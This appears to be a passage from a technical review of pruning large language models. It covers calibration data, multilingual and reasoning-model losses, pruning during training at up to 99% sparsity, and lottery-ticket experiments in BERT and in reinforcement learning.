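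Nobody has found a simple rule for predicting which calibration text will work. *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) found that the choice of text strongly affected results on sentiment classification and on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but hardly affected results on SciQ, another science test. Xu and colleagues saw little variation in a commonsense average that includes ARC-Easy, so sensitivity to calibration text isn't a fixed property of a task. *NIRVANA* (2025), which removes whole neurons and heads, reports that the quality, diversity and quantity of the text don't consistently predict the outcome. Its method tests several samples and keeps the one that produces a pruned model with output probabilities closest to the dense model's.

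### Losses in other languages

Pruning can reduce accuracy much more in other languages than English benchmarks show. *On the Limitations of Language Targeted Pruning* (2024) reports how Llama 3.1 scored after half its weights were removed on Belebele, a multilingual reading test with four answer options per question. With English calibration text, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 67.7% in English, from 73.9% to 49.7% in Arabic and from 51.8% to 34.9% in Swahili. Guessing would score 25%, and the model lost about a quarter of its accuracy above that level in English, half in Arabic and nearly two thirds in Swahili.

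Calibrating on Arabic text raised the Arabic score only to 51.6%. Matching the calibration text to the ability being tested helped far less here than it did for programming, though the choice of text also has less effect at this lower sparsity.

Choenni and Titov (2025), in *M-Wanda*, pruned six models with Wanda, using calibration text in 15 languages. Perplexity in the Llama 3 models rose substantially between 45% and 50% sparsity, most in languages with little training text. They did not find this deterioration in English when they calibrated on English alone. At 50% sparsity, the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model did no better on their tasks than the dense 3-billion-weight version, although it still had more nonzero weights.

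Choenni and Titov suspect that averaging over languages hides inputs that matter in only a few of them, so they added a term to Wanda's score that protects inputs whose activity differs between languages. This lowered the 8-billion-weight model's average perplexity at 50% sparsity from 19.59 to 18.57, a small gain that leaves most of the damage unexplained.

### Reasoning models and their own text

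A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, so most of the text it processes is its own. Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Accurately Pruned via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, therefore included the model's reasoning in the calibration data along with the problems. They had the dense model write up to 8,192 tokens on each problem and recorded the inputs to every weight matrix while it wrote. They then used SparseGPT to prune the model to preserve its outputs on this data.

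Lucas and colleagues tested the 7-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on the mathematics problems of MATH-500. The dense model scored 93.6%. At 50% sparsity it scored 74.4% after calibration on C4, 81.2% after calibration on the problem statements alone, and 90.0% when the calibration sample included the model's own reasoning. They report that their method keeps up to 95% of dense accuracy on mathematics and programming, but the smallest model benefited less. The 1.5-billion-weight version fell from 83.2% to 66.4%, keeping about 80% of its dense score.

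Pruning also made the models slower. The dense 7B model finished the test in 23 minutes, while the pruned version calibrated on C4 took 135 because it wrote much longer chains of thought. Calibrating on the model's own reasoning instead cut this to 35 minutes.

### Failing to stop

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied these long outputs in *To Reason but Not to Stop*. They pruned six reasoning models of up to 14 billion weights, mainly using SparseGPT with the models' own reasoning as calibration data, and allowed 16,384 tokens per answer. To exclude problems that were too hard even before pruning, they counted only cases in which the dense model had answered correctly. The table shows the outcomes of those cases for the 7B model, in per cent. The MATH-500 columns cover the two hardest levels of that test, and AIME-25 is a set of 30 competition problems.

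| Sparsity | MATH-500: correct | Never stops | Finished but wrong | AIME-25: correct | Never stops | Finished but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.3 | 1.3 | 5.4 | 70 | 9 | 21 |
| 50% | 91.7 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 64 | 18 | 18 |
| 60% | 77.8 | 16.8 | 5.4 | 44 | 28 | 28 |
| 70% | 25.6 | 67.5 | 7.0 | 13 | 73 | 14 |

On MATH-500, going from 50% to 60% sparsity raised failures to stop from 3.8% to 16.8%, while finished but wrong answers rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%. Even that 5.4% may be due to chance. The models choose their words partly at random, so a nearly intact model will miss some problems that the dense model happened to solve, and at 10% sparsity the share of wrong answers was also 5.4%. On AIME-25, however, the same step raised both wrong answers and failures to stop by 10 percentage points, with wrong answers going from 18% to 28%.

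Nguyen and colleagues also note that 93.5% of the finished MATH-500 answers were still correct at 60% sparsity. This figure overstates how well the pruned model reasons, because it excludes unfinished answers, and the finished ones probably include more than their share of easy problems. On AIME-25, the share of wrong answers halves between 60% and 70% sparsity even though the model has clearly become worse, because most attempts no longer reach an answer.

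The unfinished traces are better evidence that some reasoning survives. At 60% sparsity, 41.4% of the 7B model's unfinished MATH-500 traces already contained the right answer, typically after about 2,100 tokens. Nguyen and colleagues detected these answers by searching for cues such as "thus the answer", and a separate language model's judgments matched the search results on 96% of 250 traces. The other 58.6% never stated the right answer, so failure to stop may not have been the only problem.

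When a pruned model runs out of tokens on a hard problem, a higher limit rarely leads to a correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues quadrupled the token limit on AIME-25. At 50% sparsity, 36 of the 7B model's 51 unfinished attempts then finished, but only two were correct. At 60% sparsity, 10 of 68 finished, and none was correct.

#### The replay test

Pruning might have damaged the signal that makes a model stop thinking. To check, Nguyen and colleagues fed correct traces written by the dense model token by token into the pruned one, so that the pruned model's mistakes could not build up. They measured the probability that the pruned model gave to the end-of-thinking marker at the point where the dense model had stopped.

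For the 7B model on AIME-25, this probability was 0.998 at 50% sparsity, 0.957 at 60% and 0.036 at 70%. Up to 60%, then, the model would still stop correctly after a clean trace, but the text it writes itself often fails to reach such a point. At 70%, the signal to stop is itself weak.

#### Measuring the loops

Much of the excess text is repetition. Nguyen and colleagues measured the tendency to repeat at points in the dense model's traces where words such as "wait" or "hmm" mark reconsideration. At each point, they compared the log-probabilities of the first 32 tokens of two continuations: the dense model's actual next paragraph and a repeat of the previous one. On AIME-25, the dense 7B model gave the new paragraph a log-probability 15.3 nats higher than the repeat. This gap shrank to 9.6 nats at 60% sparsity and 5.0 at 70%. The same shift appeared at randomly chosen paragraphs, so the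 effect of pruning is not limited to points of reconsideration.

In the second measurement, the pruned model freely continued a trace from the dense model, starting at a point where the right answer had already appeared. A paragraph counted as repetitive if its eight-word sequences overlapped heavily with those of an earlier paragraph. Pruning made the model somewhat more likely to start repeating itself and much more likely to continue once it had started. The chance that a repetitive paragraph would follow a new one rose from 2.6% in the dense model to 6.4% at 60% sparsity, while the chance that one repetitive paragraph would follow another rose from 2.9% to 32.7%.

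Jha (2026), in *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts*, found loops after a very different kind of pruning. The model, Ornith-1.5-122B, has 256 feed-forward blocks, called experts, in every layer and uses eight for each token. After Jha removed three quarters of the experts, the model's replies to 44 of 120 programming problems ended in word-for-word loops. The unpruned model, stored at the same low numerical precision, produced none, so low precision alone was not the cause. On 130 new problems, stopping a looping reply and trying again raised the number solved from 89 to 104 without changing any weight.

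#### The steering repair

Nguyen and colleagues then tried to correct the failure while the model was running. They sampled many continuations of the same starting text and divided them into those that finished and those that ran out of tokens. They averaged the residual stream over each group and took the difference between the averages as a direction that leads towards finishing. As the pruned model generated text, they added this direction to the residual stream at one layer for every token.

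Before pruning, the 14B model averaged 71.9% accuracy over MATH-500, AIME-25 and a set of programming problems. At 50% sparsity, steering raised accuracy from 60.2% to 63.9%, recovering about a third of the loss. At 60% sparsity, it raised accuracy from 44.0% to 47.1%, recovering about a ninth. Some of the gain may come from correcting a problem that dense models also have. In a 1.5B model with only 10% of its weights removed, steering lifted accuracy above that of the unsteered dense model, which suggests that dense models also generate text for too long.

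At 60% sparsity, steering raised the 14B model's score on the programming problems from 37.6% to 42.9%, while training small corrections to the surviving weights raised it to 51.8%. The corrections could teach new skills as well as restore old ones, so the comparison does not cleanly measure what pruning destroyed. Still, the modest effect of steering suggests that by 60% sparsity these models have lost more than the ability to stop.

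### Hard problems and particular inputs

Even with suitable calibration data, a pruned model can lose little accuracy on easy tests but much more on hard ones. Jing, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models*, removed feed-forward neurons holding 20% of the weights in the layers of the same 7B model, using the model's own reasoning as calibration data. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems, and by 3.1 on MATH-500. On AIME problems it fell by 14.0 points, from 49.5% to 35.5%.

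The same pattern appears within MATH-500. Jing and colleagues grouped its problems by how much reasoning they usually require. The pruned model lost no accuracy on the half requiring the least reasoning but lost 10.5 points on the fifth requiring the most. On GSM8K it stayed accurate but used about twice as many tokens, 799 instead of 386.

Jing and colleagues then tested whether particular neurons were responsible for unnecessary reasoning. They compared each neuron's activity on a short and a long correct solution to the same problem, and favored pruning those that were more active on the long one. This changed about 5% of the pruning choices. It shortened the reasoning by 8.0% on GSM8K and 2.9% on MATH-500, with almost no effect on accuracy, but did not shorten it on AIME. The selected neurons were spread through the network and mostly did not respond to particular words. They were more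 active throughout long solutions, so these experiments give no sign that a small group of neurons is specifically responsible for unnecessary reasoning.

Averages can hide changes on individual inputs too. In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2025) trained 30 copies of BERT with pruning and 30 without, then compared the two groups' majority predictions on each input. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the most accurate pruning method changed the majority prediction on 5% of inputs at 50% sparsity and 13% at 90%. The pruned copies were trained further after pruning, so retraining does not prevent such changes.

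Accuracy fell much more on these inputs than on the whole test. This is partly because of how Tropeano and colleagues selected them, since inputs whose predictions did not change contribute little to any drop in accuracy. The selection does not explain why these inputs tended to be longer and to contain more difficult words. In the training data, disagreements were also concentrated among the examples that most influenced what the model learned.

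## Deleting up to 99% of weights while training continues

One-shot pruning ruins models of 7 billion weights at around 70% sparsity. If training continues during pruning, the same models can still predict text at much higher sparsity. *The Unseen Frontier* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) reports reaching 90% with a method called ELSA, and *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports reaching 99% with one called BEST. With 1% of its weights left after BEST, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 19.67, compared with 5.47 for the dense model. But training changes the remaining weights, so this doesn't show that 1% of the dense model's weights carried its function.

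### How BEST and ELSA work

BEST gives each weight w_i the score

score = ½ · v_i · w_i²

where v_i is a running average of the squared gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. This is the estimate from Optimal Brain Damage, with v_i as an approximation to the curvature. Adam, the optimiser that trains the model, already keeps these averages, so the score costs almost nothing to compute.

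Unlike Wanda and SparseGPT, BEST estimates how much pruning raises the whole model's loss, so it can rank all the weights together and prune some matrices more heavily than others. On OPT-125M at 90% sparsity, ranking across the whole model instead of within each layer lowered perplexity from 44.49 to 43.84. When Jang and colleagues scored weights by size alone, the same change raised perplexity from 47.62 to 54.79, because it removed far too much from some attention matrices.

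The pruning is gradual:

1. Train the model on ordinary text for 40 steps.
2. Score the remaining weights at their current values and delete the lowest-scoring ones until sparsity reaches the scheduled level.
3. Repeat until there have been 50 rounds, which takes 2,000 steps.
4. Fix the mask and train the remaining weights for another 2,000 steps.

The schedule follows a cubic curve:

sparsity after t steps = final sparsity × (1 − (1 − t ÷ 2,000)³)

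With a target of 99%, sparsity reaches 57% after 500 steps and 87% after 1,000. BEST deletes most of the weights early and slows down as fewer remain. The whole run uses 524 million tokens and takes about ten hours on four graphics processors. Llama 2's original training used about 2 trillion tokens, nearly 4,000 times as many.

ELSA keeps a dense copy and a sparse copy of the weights. It trains the dense copy to predict text while pulling it towards the sparse one. It regularly rebuilds the sparse copy from the dense one, keeping the weights with the highest curvature-based scores. A third set of numbers accumulates the remaining differences and adjusts the pull until the two copies agree. At 90% sparsity, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 26.97 with ELSA and 42.40 with Wanda followed by full retraining, which used similar compute. Lee and colleagues describe pruning to almost 90% "without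 significant performance degradation", which understates a fivefold rise in perplexity.

### Perplexity from 70% to 99%

The table shows WikiText perplexities for Llama-2-7B. For the fourth column, Jang and colleagues pruned once with SparseGPT, fixed the mask and trained the remaining weights on as many tokens as BEST used.

| Sparsity | Weights left in the layers | SparseGPT alone | SparseGPT, then training | BEST |
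|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (dense) | 6.48 billion | 5.47 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| 70% | 1.94 billion | 26.02 | 7.74 | 7.52 |
| 90% | 648 million | 1,514 | 13.41 | 11.60 |
| 95% | 324 million | 5,619 | 18.75 | 13.48 |
| 99% | 65 million | numerical failure | 35.53 | 19.67 |

At 90% sparsity, most of the recovery comes from training. SparseGPT alone raises the loss by 5.62 nats, and training with its mask fixed removes 4.73 nats of that increase. BEST's better selection and gradual schedule remove only another 0.14. Even magnitude pruning, which fails numerically at this sparsity without training, reaches a perplexity of 13.18 after the same training, slightly better than SparseGPT's mask. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* similarly reports that, after a lighter adjustment of the remaining weights, the differences between pruning rules shrank as models grew.

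The choice of which weights to delete matters more at 99%. After training, magnitude pruning's mask gives a perplexity of 50.40 and SparseGPT's gives 35.53. Using BEST's score to delete the weights all at once gives 28.35, and using it to delete them gradually gives 19.67.

Structured pruning gives mixed evidence on whether it matters which units are kept. *DRPruning* (2024) reports that runs with different random seeds kept noticeably different units but reached about the same perplexity, which suggests that many units are interchangeable. In *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, however, a better mask improved accuracy more than training after pruning did. A mask for Llama-2-7B learned on 30 million tokens, with the weights frozen, gave an average accuracy of 64.82%. A simpler mask gave 59.44%, and training small corrections on 120 million tokens raised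 this only to 62.98%.

The amount and kind of training text also have a large effect at 99% sparsity. With ELSA's budget of 67 million tokens of C4 web pages, BEST reached a perplexity of 41.05, compared with ELSA's 55.94. BEST's main run used eight times as many tokens from a more varied collection and reached 19.67. This change in training text reduced the loss more than replacing ELSA with BEST did.

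At 99% sparsity, Llama-2-13B has about twice as many weights left as Llama-2-7B but a higher perplexity, 22.07. Training settings may explain this, because Jang and colleagues trained the smaller model with a learning rate five times as high.

The share of weights that remain is probably also higher than 1%. Jang and colleagues' breakdown of sparsity by matrix covers only matrices inside the layers. Pruning methods usually leave the embedding table and output matrix intact. If BEST does too, those two matrices keep 262 million weights, four times as many as remain in all 32 layers together.

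### Abilities lost despite low perplexity

These models lose much more ability than their perplexity suggests. The next table shows BEST's results on the base version of Qwen3-8B. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems, and NQ-Open consists of factual questions without supporting text. The multiple-choice column is an average over seven tasks.

| Sparsity | Perplexity | Multiple choice (%) | NQ-Open (%) | GSM8K (%) |
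|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.93 | 65.1 | 25.9 | 87.64 |
| 70% | 9.00 | 57.8 | 14.4 | 28.05 |
| 90% | 13.49 | 44.8 | 5.6 | 2.35 |
| 95% | 16.08 | 41.6 | 3.6 | 2.88 |
| 99% | 23.39 | 39.0 | 1.0 | 2.12 |

At 70% sparsity the loss rises by only 0.26 nats, but the model loses two thirds of its GSM8K score and almost half of its NQ-Open score. In one GSM8K problem, a woman earns $10 an hour for the first 40 hours and 1.2 times that rate afterward, and the model has to calculate her pay for 45 hours. At 70% sparsity the model worked out the overtime rate of $12 but added one hour of overtime instead of five, so it answered $412 instead of $460. At 95% it repeated fragments of the question, much like the loops in reasoning models pruned without retraining.

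At 99% sparsity, BEST's multiple-choice average of 39.0% is weaker than it looks, because models ruined by one-shot pruning to the same sparsity still score between 32% and 35%. The model's clearest remaining skill is on ARC-Easy, where it scores 42%, compared with 25% for guessing.

Jang and colleagues trained on general text and did not adapt the models to these tests, so training on mathematics might restore some of the lost arithmetic ability. Even that would not show whether the remaining weights had kept the skill or relearned it.

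### Did the remaining weights already carry the function?

The 1% of weights that remained might have already carried the function in the dense model, or they might have learned to predict text anew during the 4,000 training steps. Training might also have transferred the function to them from the weights that BEST later deleted.

All three one-shot methods produce useless models at 99% sparsity, so they provide no evidence that 1% of the original weights could work unchanged. A better mask could exist, but BEST did not find one either, because it selects weights that training has already changed.

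Gradual pruning may work better than sudden pruning at 99% sparsity because the remaining weights can take over the function of other weights before those are deleted. But gradual pruning also rescores the weights after each stretch of training, so it may simply select a better set of weights to keep.

Research on pruning during a model's original training supports the idea that deleted weights can have a lasting benefit. *The Journey Matters* (2025) reports that the final loss of both sparse and dense models depends on the average number of weights over the whole of training, so weights deleted before the end still help. This rule cannot predict BEST's results, because Llama-2-7B was dense for more than 99.9% of its training and the rule would predict almost no damage.

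Pretraining may also give BEST's remaining weights the right signs, even if their sizes change. Something similar happened in an image network that Nittala, Gadhikar and colleagues (2026) trained by alternating dense and sparse phases in *AC/DC on a Budget*. Most weights in the final mask had settled on a positive or negative sign by the end of the first dense phase, and later sign changes came mainly in phases when the deleted weights returned. Jang and colleagues do not report how many signs changed in BEST.

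Jang and colleagues don't include two controls that would help separate these explanations. One is to train with a random mask of the same sparsity on the same text, which would show how much the choice of weights matters. The other is to keep BEST's final mask but start its weights from random values, to test how much the inherited values contribute.

### Random weights in the same mask

The closest available control is at 50% sparsity. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a dense model with the Llama-3.1-8B architecture on 200 billion tokens, pruned half its weights and trained the rest on another 50 billion. They also trained the same sparse network from random weights. The table shows their results with masks from Wanda, with accuracy averaged over eight tasks.

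| Starting weights | Training of the sparse network | Perplexity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited from the dense model | 50 billion tokens | 8.37 | 68.1 |
| Random | 50 billion tokens | 10.66 | 61.6 |
| Random | 250 billion tokens | 8.57 | 67.2 |

With equal training after pruning, inherited weights give a clear advantage over random ones. Almost all of it disappears when the randomly initialized network trains on as many tokens as the dense and sparse phases combined. The remaining difference is small, and Xu and colleagues did not measure how much results vary between runs. Retraining did more than repair the damage from pruning, since the retrained network predicts WikiText better than the dense model it came from, which had a perplexity of 9.0.

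Inherited weights can make relearning easier even when the pruned network can no longer predict text. In one test, Xu and colleagues halved the same dense model by narrowing its residual stream and feed-forward blocks. Perplexity rose to about 37,000, but 50 billion tokens of training brought it down to 9.01. A network of the same shape that started from random weights reached only 11.17.

This head start sometimes disappears with heavier pruning. Xu and colleagues conclude that it vanishes near 81% pruning, but their results show this only when whole layers are removed. With two of 32 layers left, inherited weights gave a perplexity of 25.5 and random ones 25.2. When they narrowed the network by a similar amount instead, inherited weights gave 9.7 and random ones 14.1. They did not test deleting more than 50% of individual weights.

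BEST's small training budget is the best reason to think that its networks inherit something from the original model even with 99% of weights deleted. In the run with 67 million tokens, Llama-2-7B was trained on about one token for each weight left in its layers and still reached a perplexity of 41.05. A dense model of 4.5 billion weights that Xu and colleagues trained from random values needed 10 billion tokens to reach 19.3. These perplexities are not directly comparable because the two models divide text into tokens differently, but a network with 65 million weights in its layers is unlikely to have learned so much from 67 million tokens alone.

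### Sparse models against small dense ones

Jang and colleagues also compared pruned models with small dense models that have about as many weights. OPT-1.3B at 90.5% sparsity had a perplexity of 25.23, versus 27.60 for the dense OPT-125M. Qwen2.5-1.5B at 67% sparsity had a perplexity of 12.03, versus 12.87 for the dense Qwen2.5-0.5B. In both comparisons, the pruned model's loss was lower by less than 0.1 nats.

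Sparse networks can beat dense ones with the same number of nonzero weights even when both start from random values, so these wins alone do not show that the pruned models inherited anything. According to *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, an image transformer at 75% sparsity performs about as well as a dense one with 2.17 times as many nonzero weights. In *When Data Is Scarce*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found a more limited benefit in language models trained on up to 2.6 billion unique tokens. As they increased sparsity with the number of nonzero weights fixed, the loss fell at first, then levelled off or rose slightly. They suggest that these networks had too little data to use the larger set of possible connections.

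The small dense models had a full pretraining run, whereas the pruned ones had only 524 million tokens to recover, so much of the pruned models' performance probably comes from the larger models they were cut from. Jang and colleagues did not measure how much by training small dense models from random weights on the same 524 million tokens. They also did not compare models pruned to 95% or 99% sparsity with small dense ones.

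## Lottery-ticket experiments on transformers

BEST continues training the remaining weights from their pretrained values. In a lottery-ticket experiment, the researcher instead resets them to the values they had early in training and trains them alone. If this subnetwork performs as well as the dense model, it could have learned the task without the other weights. As with BEST, this does not show that the dense model relies on the same weights for the task.

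### The hypothesis and the procedure

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed that a dense, randomly initialized network contains a much smaller subnetwork, called a winning ticket, that can match it when trained alone from the same starting values. More precisely, the hypothesis is that if the dense network starts from weights θ₀ and reaches accuracy a after j training steps, then there is a mask m, with far fewer ones than zeros, such that the network starting from m ⊙ θ₀ reaches accuracy a′ ≥ a after j′ ≤ j steps.

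To find winning tickets they used iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Give the network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
4. Reset the other weights to their saved values.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the network is sparse enough.

Each round keeps 80% of the remaining weights, so n rounds leave 0.8ⁿ of the original weights. Three rounds leave 51.2%, ten leave 10.7% and fifteen leave 3.5%. Every round includes a full training run, so finding a ticket takes far more compute than training the dense network once.

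Frankle and Carbin pruned a network of 266,000 weights that classified handwritten digits. With 21% of its weights left, it reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the dense network. Its accuracy stayed at or above the dense level until only about 3% of the weights remained. As a control, they kept each pruned network's connections but drew new random starting values for the weights. Accuracy then fell below the dense level with 21% of the weights left, so the pattern of connections alone does not explain why the tickets work.

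They also conjectured that ordinary training succeeds by finding and training a subset of weights with lucky starting values. Large networks would then be easier to train because they contain more such subsets. They did not test the conjecture, and the existence of winning tickets does not prove it.

### Why large networks need rewinding

Resetting a pruned network's weights to their initial values stops working in larger image classifiers. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, pruned ResNet-20 to 17% of its weights, reset those weights to their initial values and retrained the network. Its accuracy was 3.2 points below the unpruned network's 91.7%. Keeping a random 17% of the weights worked just as well, reaching 88.6%.

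They trace the failure to randomness in training, such as the order in which the network sees its examples. To measure its effect, they trained two copies of a network from the same weights with different random orders, giving final weights W₁ and W₂. They then tested networks on the straight line between the two:

W(α) = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, for α from 0 to 1

A network counts as stable if the highest error along the line between the two copies is less than 2 percentage points above the copies' average error. Both copies have then reached the same connected region of low error. Only the small digit classifier was stable from the start. In the other networks, error midway along the line rose to the level of random guessing. Dense ResNet-20 became stable after 3% of its training, and the larger ResNet-50 after about 20%.

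Pruned subnetworks matched the dense network only when they were stable too. In large networks, this required rewinding the remaining weights to an early training step instead of step zero. This is probably because a mask comes from one particular trained solution. If the network isn't yet stable, retraining may lead to a different solution that needs some of the deleted weights. Stability and success consistently occurred together, which supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

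Rewinding also weakens the hypothesis, because the subnetwork starts from weights that dense training has already shaped. It requires a lot of training as well. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (Arora and Teuscher, 2025) reports that pruning ResNet-20 to 1.4% of its weights took 3,058 passes through the training data with rewinding, compared with 160 for a method that prunes before training.

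### Tickets in BERT

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020) started from BERT's pretrained weights instead of random ones. In each round they trained the 110-million-weight version of BERT on a task, deleted the smallest 10% of the remaining weights and reset the others to their pretrained values. They found tickets at sparsities from 40% to 90%, depending on the task. For six of the eleven tasks, the table gives the highest sparsity at which they found a ticket, with the scores after training.

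| Task | Sparsity | Dense BERT | Ticket | Random mask, pretrained weights | Ticket's mask, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (SQuAD) | 40% | 88.1 | 87.7 | 31.8 | 18.6 |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 50% | 54.5 | 53.8 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 60% | 92.1 | 91.9 | 83.1 | 80.2 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 70% | 82.4 | 82.6 | 67.5 | 61.0 |
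| Filling in missing words (BERT's pretraining task) | 70% | 63.5 | 63.2 | 32.3 | 14.4 |
| Whether two questions mean the same (QQP) | 90% | 90.2 | 90.0 | 76.3 | 77.0 |

A BERT ticket needs both its mask and its pretrained values, and the values must stay in their original positions. When Chen and colleagues shuffled them within each layer, the MNLI score fell to 70.1.

Only QQP supports the upper end of the range. WNLI, a small test of what pronouns refer to, is the only other task with a ticket at 90% sparsity, but dense BERT scores just 54.9% on it. Always giving the most common answer scores 56%, according to *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky, 2020), so BERT had no ability on this task to lose. The standard for success is also looser on noisy tasks, because Chen and colleagues count a subnetwork as a ticket if its score comes within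 one standard deviation of dense BERT's. That margin is 3.6 points on RTE, which also tests whether one sentence follows from another.

BERT's tickets did not need rewinding to a later step. Rewinding to a point partway through training on the task raised the MNLI score by less than a point and lowered the RTE score by about four points. Pretraining apparently serves the same purpose as early training in an image network. Because the tickets started from pretrained weights, these results don't show that a sparse transformer could learn language from random weights.

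Chen and colleagues also tested whether a mask found on one task works on others. At 70% sparsity, the mask from the pretraining task did at least as well on every other task as that task's own mask. They call this mask universal, but it did not always match dense BERT because some tasks cannot tolerate 70% sparsity. When they pruned to the highest sparsity each task had tolerated, the pretraining mask gave a winning ticket on five of the ten other tasks. It came within half a point on three more and fell short by 1.6 and 2.6 points on the last two.

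Masks from the other tasks transferred less well. Apart from the pretraining task, only MNLI and SQuAD produced masks that worked on more than two other tasks, and both have large training sets. The mask from WNLI, which has a tiny training set, worked on no other task.

### Even bad subnetworks can learn

Prasanna and colleagues also tested the parts of BERT that pruning would discard. They trained BERT on a task and pruned it for as long as it kept 90% of its score, once by deleting the smallest weights and once by removing whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks with low importance scores. They then reset three subnetworks of the same size to their pretrained weights and trained them again: the "good" one that remained after pruning, a random one, and a "bad" one made of the discarded parts, topped up with randomly chosen good parts.

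With structured pruning, the random subnetworks mostly did about as well as the good ones. Even the bad ones averaged 0.67 over nine tasks, about the same as an older type of network with pretrained word representations (0.68). A BERT of the same size with random weights averaged 0.52. The bad subnetwork scored 80% on MNLI, close to the 82% that Chen and colleagues report for dense BERT. When Prasanna and colleagues deleted individual weights instead, the bad subnetworks averaged only 0.51.

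Most good subnetworks kept more than half of the model, so there were too few rejected parts to build a bad subnetwork of equal size, and the rest had to come from the good one. If the good subnetwork has 60% of the parts, for example, the bad one has the other 40% plus 20% taken from the good one, which is a third of its total. The experiment shows that most mixtures of BERT's heads and blocks can learn these tasks, but not that the rejected parts could learn them alone.

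Random selection may do less harm in structured pruning because removing whole heads leaves the remaining heads intact, while removing individual weights at random damages every head and neuron.

The good structured subnetworks also varied between runs. Prasanna and colleagues repeated the search five times per task, changing the random starting values of the small classifier on top of BERT. Agreement between runs on which heads to keep, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.15 to 0.32. Most heads had similarly low importance scores, so which one to remove next was nearly arbitrary. The heads and blocks that remained in all five runs contained only 10 to 26% of the weights for most tasks. Trained alone, they scored about 10 points lower on average.

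### What makes a BERT ticket special

A good mask probably works by preserving what the pretrained network can already do, rather than by isolating the one place where BERT stores what a task needs, since the good heads change from run to run. *Learning to Win Lottery Tickets in BERT Transfer via Task-agnostic Mask Training* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2022) found that subnetworks that were better at filling in missing words right after pruning also tended to do better on other tasks after further training.

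They tested this by freezing BERT's weights and training only the mask, either to keep predictions of missing words accurate or to keep the network's internal activity close to dense BERT's. Overall, the resulting subnetworks learned new tasks better than those found by magnitude pruning. So the weights that carry BERT's general language ability are also a good starting point for learning new tasks.

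Arora and Teuscher found something similar in image networks. They froze a network early in training and searched for a mask that kept the pruned network's outputs close to those of the dense network. With 1.4% of its weights left, ResNet-20 reached 80.3% accuracy after training. Iterative pruning with rewinding reached 80.9% but took about ten times as much computation.

#### Essential sparsity

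At moderate sparsity, finding a BERT ticket doesn't require repeated training. *The Emergence of Essential Sparsity in Large Pre-trained Models* describes deleting the smallest pretrained weights in one step and then training the rest on a task. As more weights are deleted, performance stays almost level at first and then drops sharply. The paper defines essential sparsity as the point beyond which deleting slightly more weights puts performance more than 1% below the dense model's.

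Across several language and image transformers, this point usually came after 30 to 50% of the weights were removed. It depended on the task and did not rise with model size. On RTE, BERT could lose about 60% of its weights before the drop, but OPT-1.3B, with roughly ten times as many, could lose only 40%.

Below 50% sparsity, iterative pruning gave BERT no significant advantage over this one-step method. The two methods also kept nearly the same weights, with a cosine similarity above 0.96 between their masks at 10 to 40% sparsity. For two masks of equal sparsity, cosine similarity is the share of the weights kept by one mask that the other also keeps. Two random masks would score 0.9 at 10% sparsity, so a high score there is weak evidence that the methods agree, but at 40% they would score only 0.6. Training on a task probably changes the pretrained weights too little to alter their ranking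 by magnitude. At higher sparsity the masks diverge, and iterative pruning does better because it adapts the mask to the task.

The paper describes the weights below the threshold as removable "for free", but most of its tests trained the model after pruning. Those tests show that the remaining weights can still learn a task, not that the deleted ones did nothing. The only large model the researchers tested without retraining was Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on Llama. It also kept its score on MMLU exam questions up to a threshold, although multiple-choice scores can hide damage. In other work, deleting the smallest half of Llama-7B's weights without retraining tripled its perplexity.

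### Random subsets in reinforcement learning

Reasoning models learn partly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained only a random 1% of a pretrained model's weights this way. They froze the other 99% at their pretrained values instead of deleting them, so every weight still took part in the model's computations.

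They tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights on mathematics problems and on sorting lists of names. They drew 20 random masks at a density of 1%, and nearly all of them matched or beat training every weight. They then tried five masks at each of several lower densities:

| Share of weights trained | Number in the 1.5B model | Result compared with training all weights |
|---|---|---|
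| 1% to 0.05% | 15 million to 770,000 | Similar, sometimes slightly better or worse |
| 0.01% | 150,000 | Much worse |
| 0.001% | 15,000 | Training collapses |

As a further control, they chose the trainable 1% of weights entirely from the first layer or entirely from the last. Both choices did worse than picking 1% at random from the whole network. So the location of the trainable weights matters to some extent, even though no particular set is necessary.

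Adewuyi and colleagues stress how little the successful masks overlap, but random selection would produce the same overlap. About 0.5% of the weights that appear in either of two masks appear in both. Two random masks of density p overlap by p ÷ (2 − p), which is also about 0.5% when p is 1%. The important result is that nearly all the masks worked, which rules out a single small set of weights that reinforcement learning must change. It does not show that 1% of the weights could solve the problems alone, and deleting the other 99% in one step would ruin the model.

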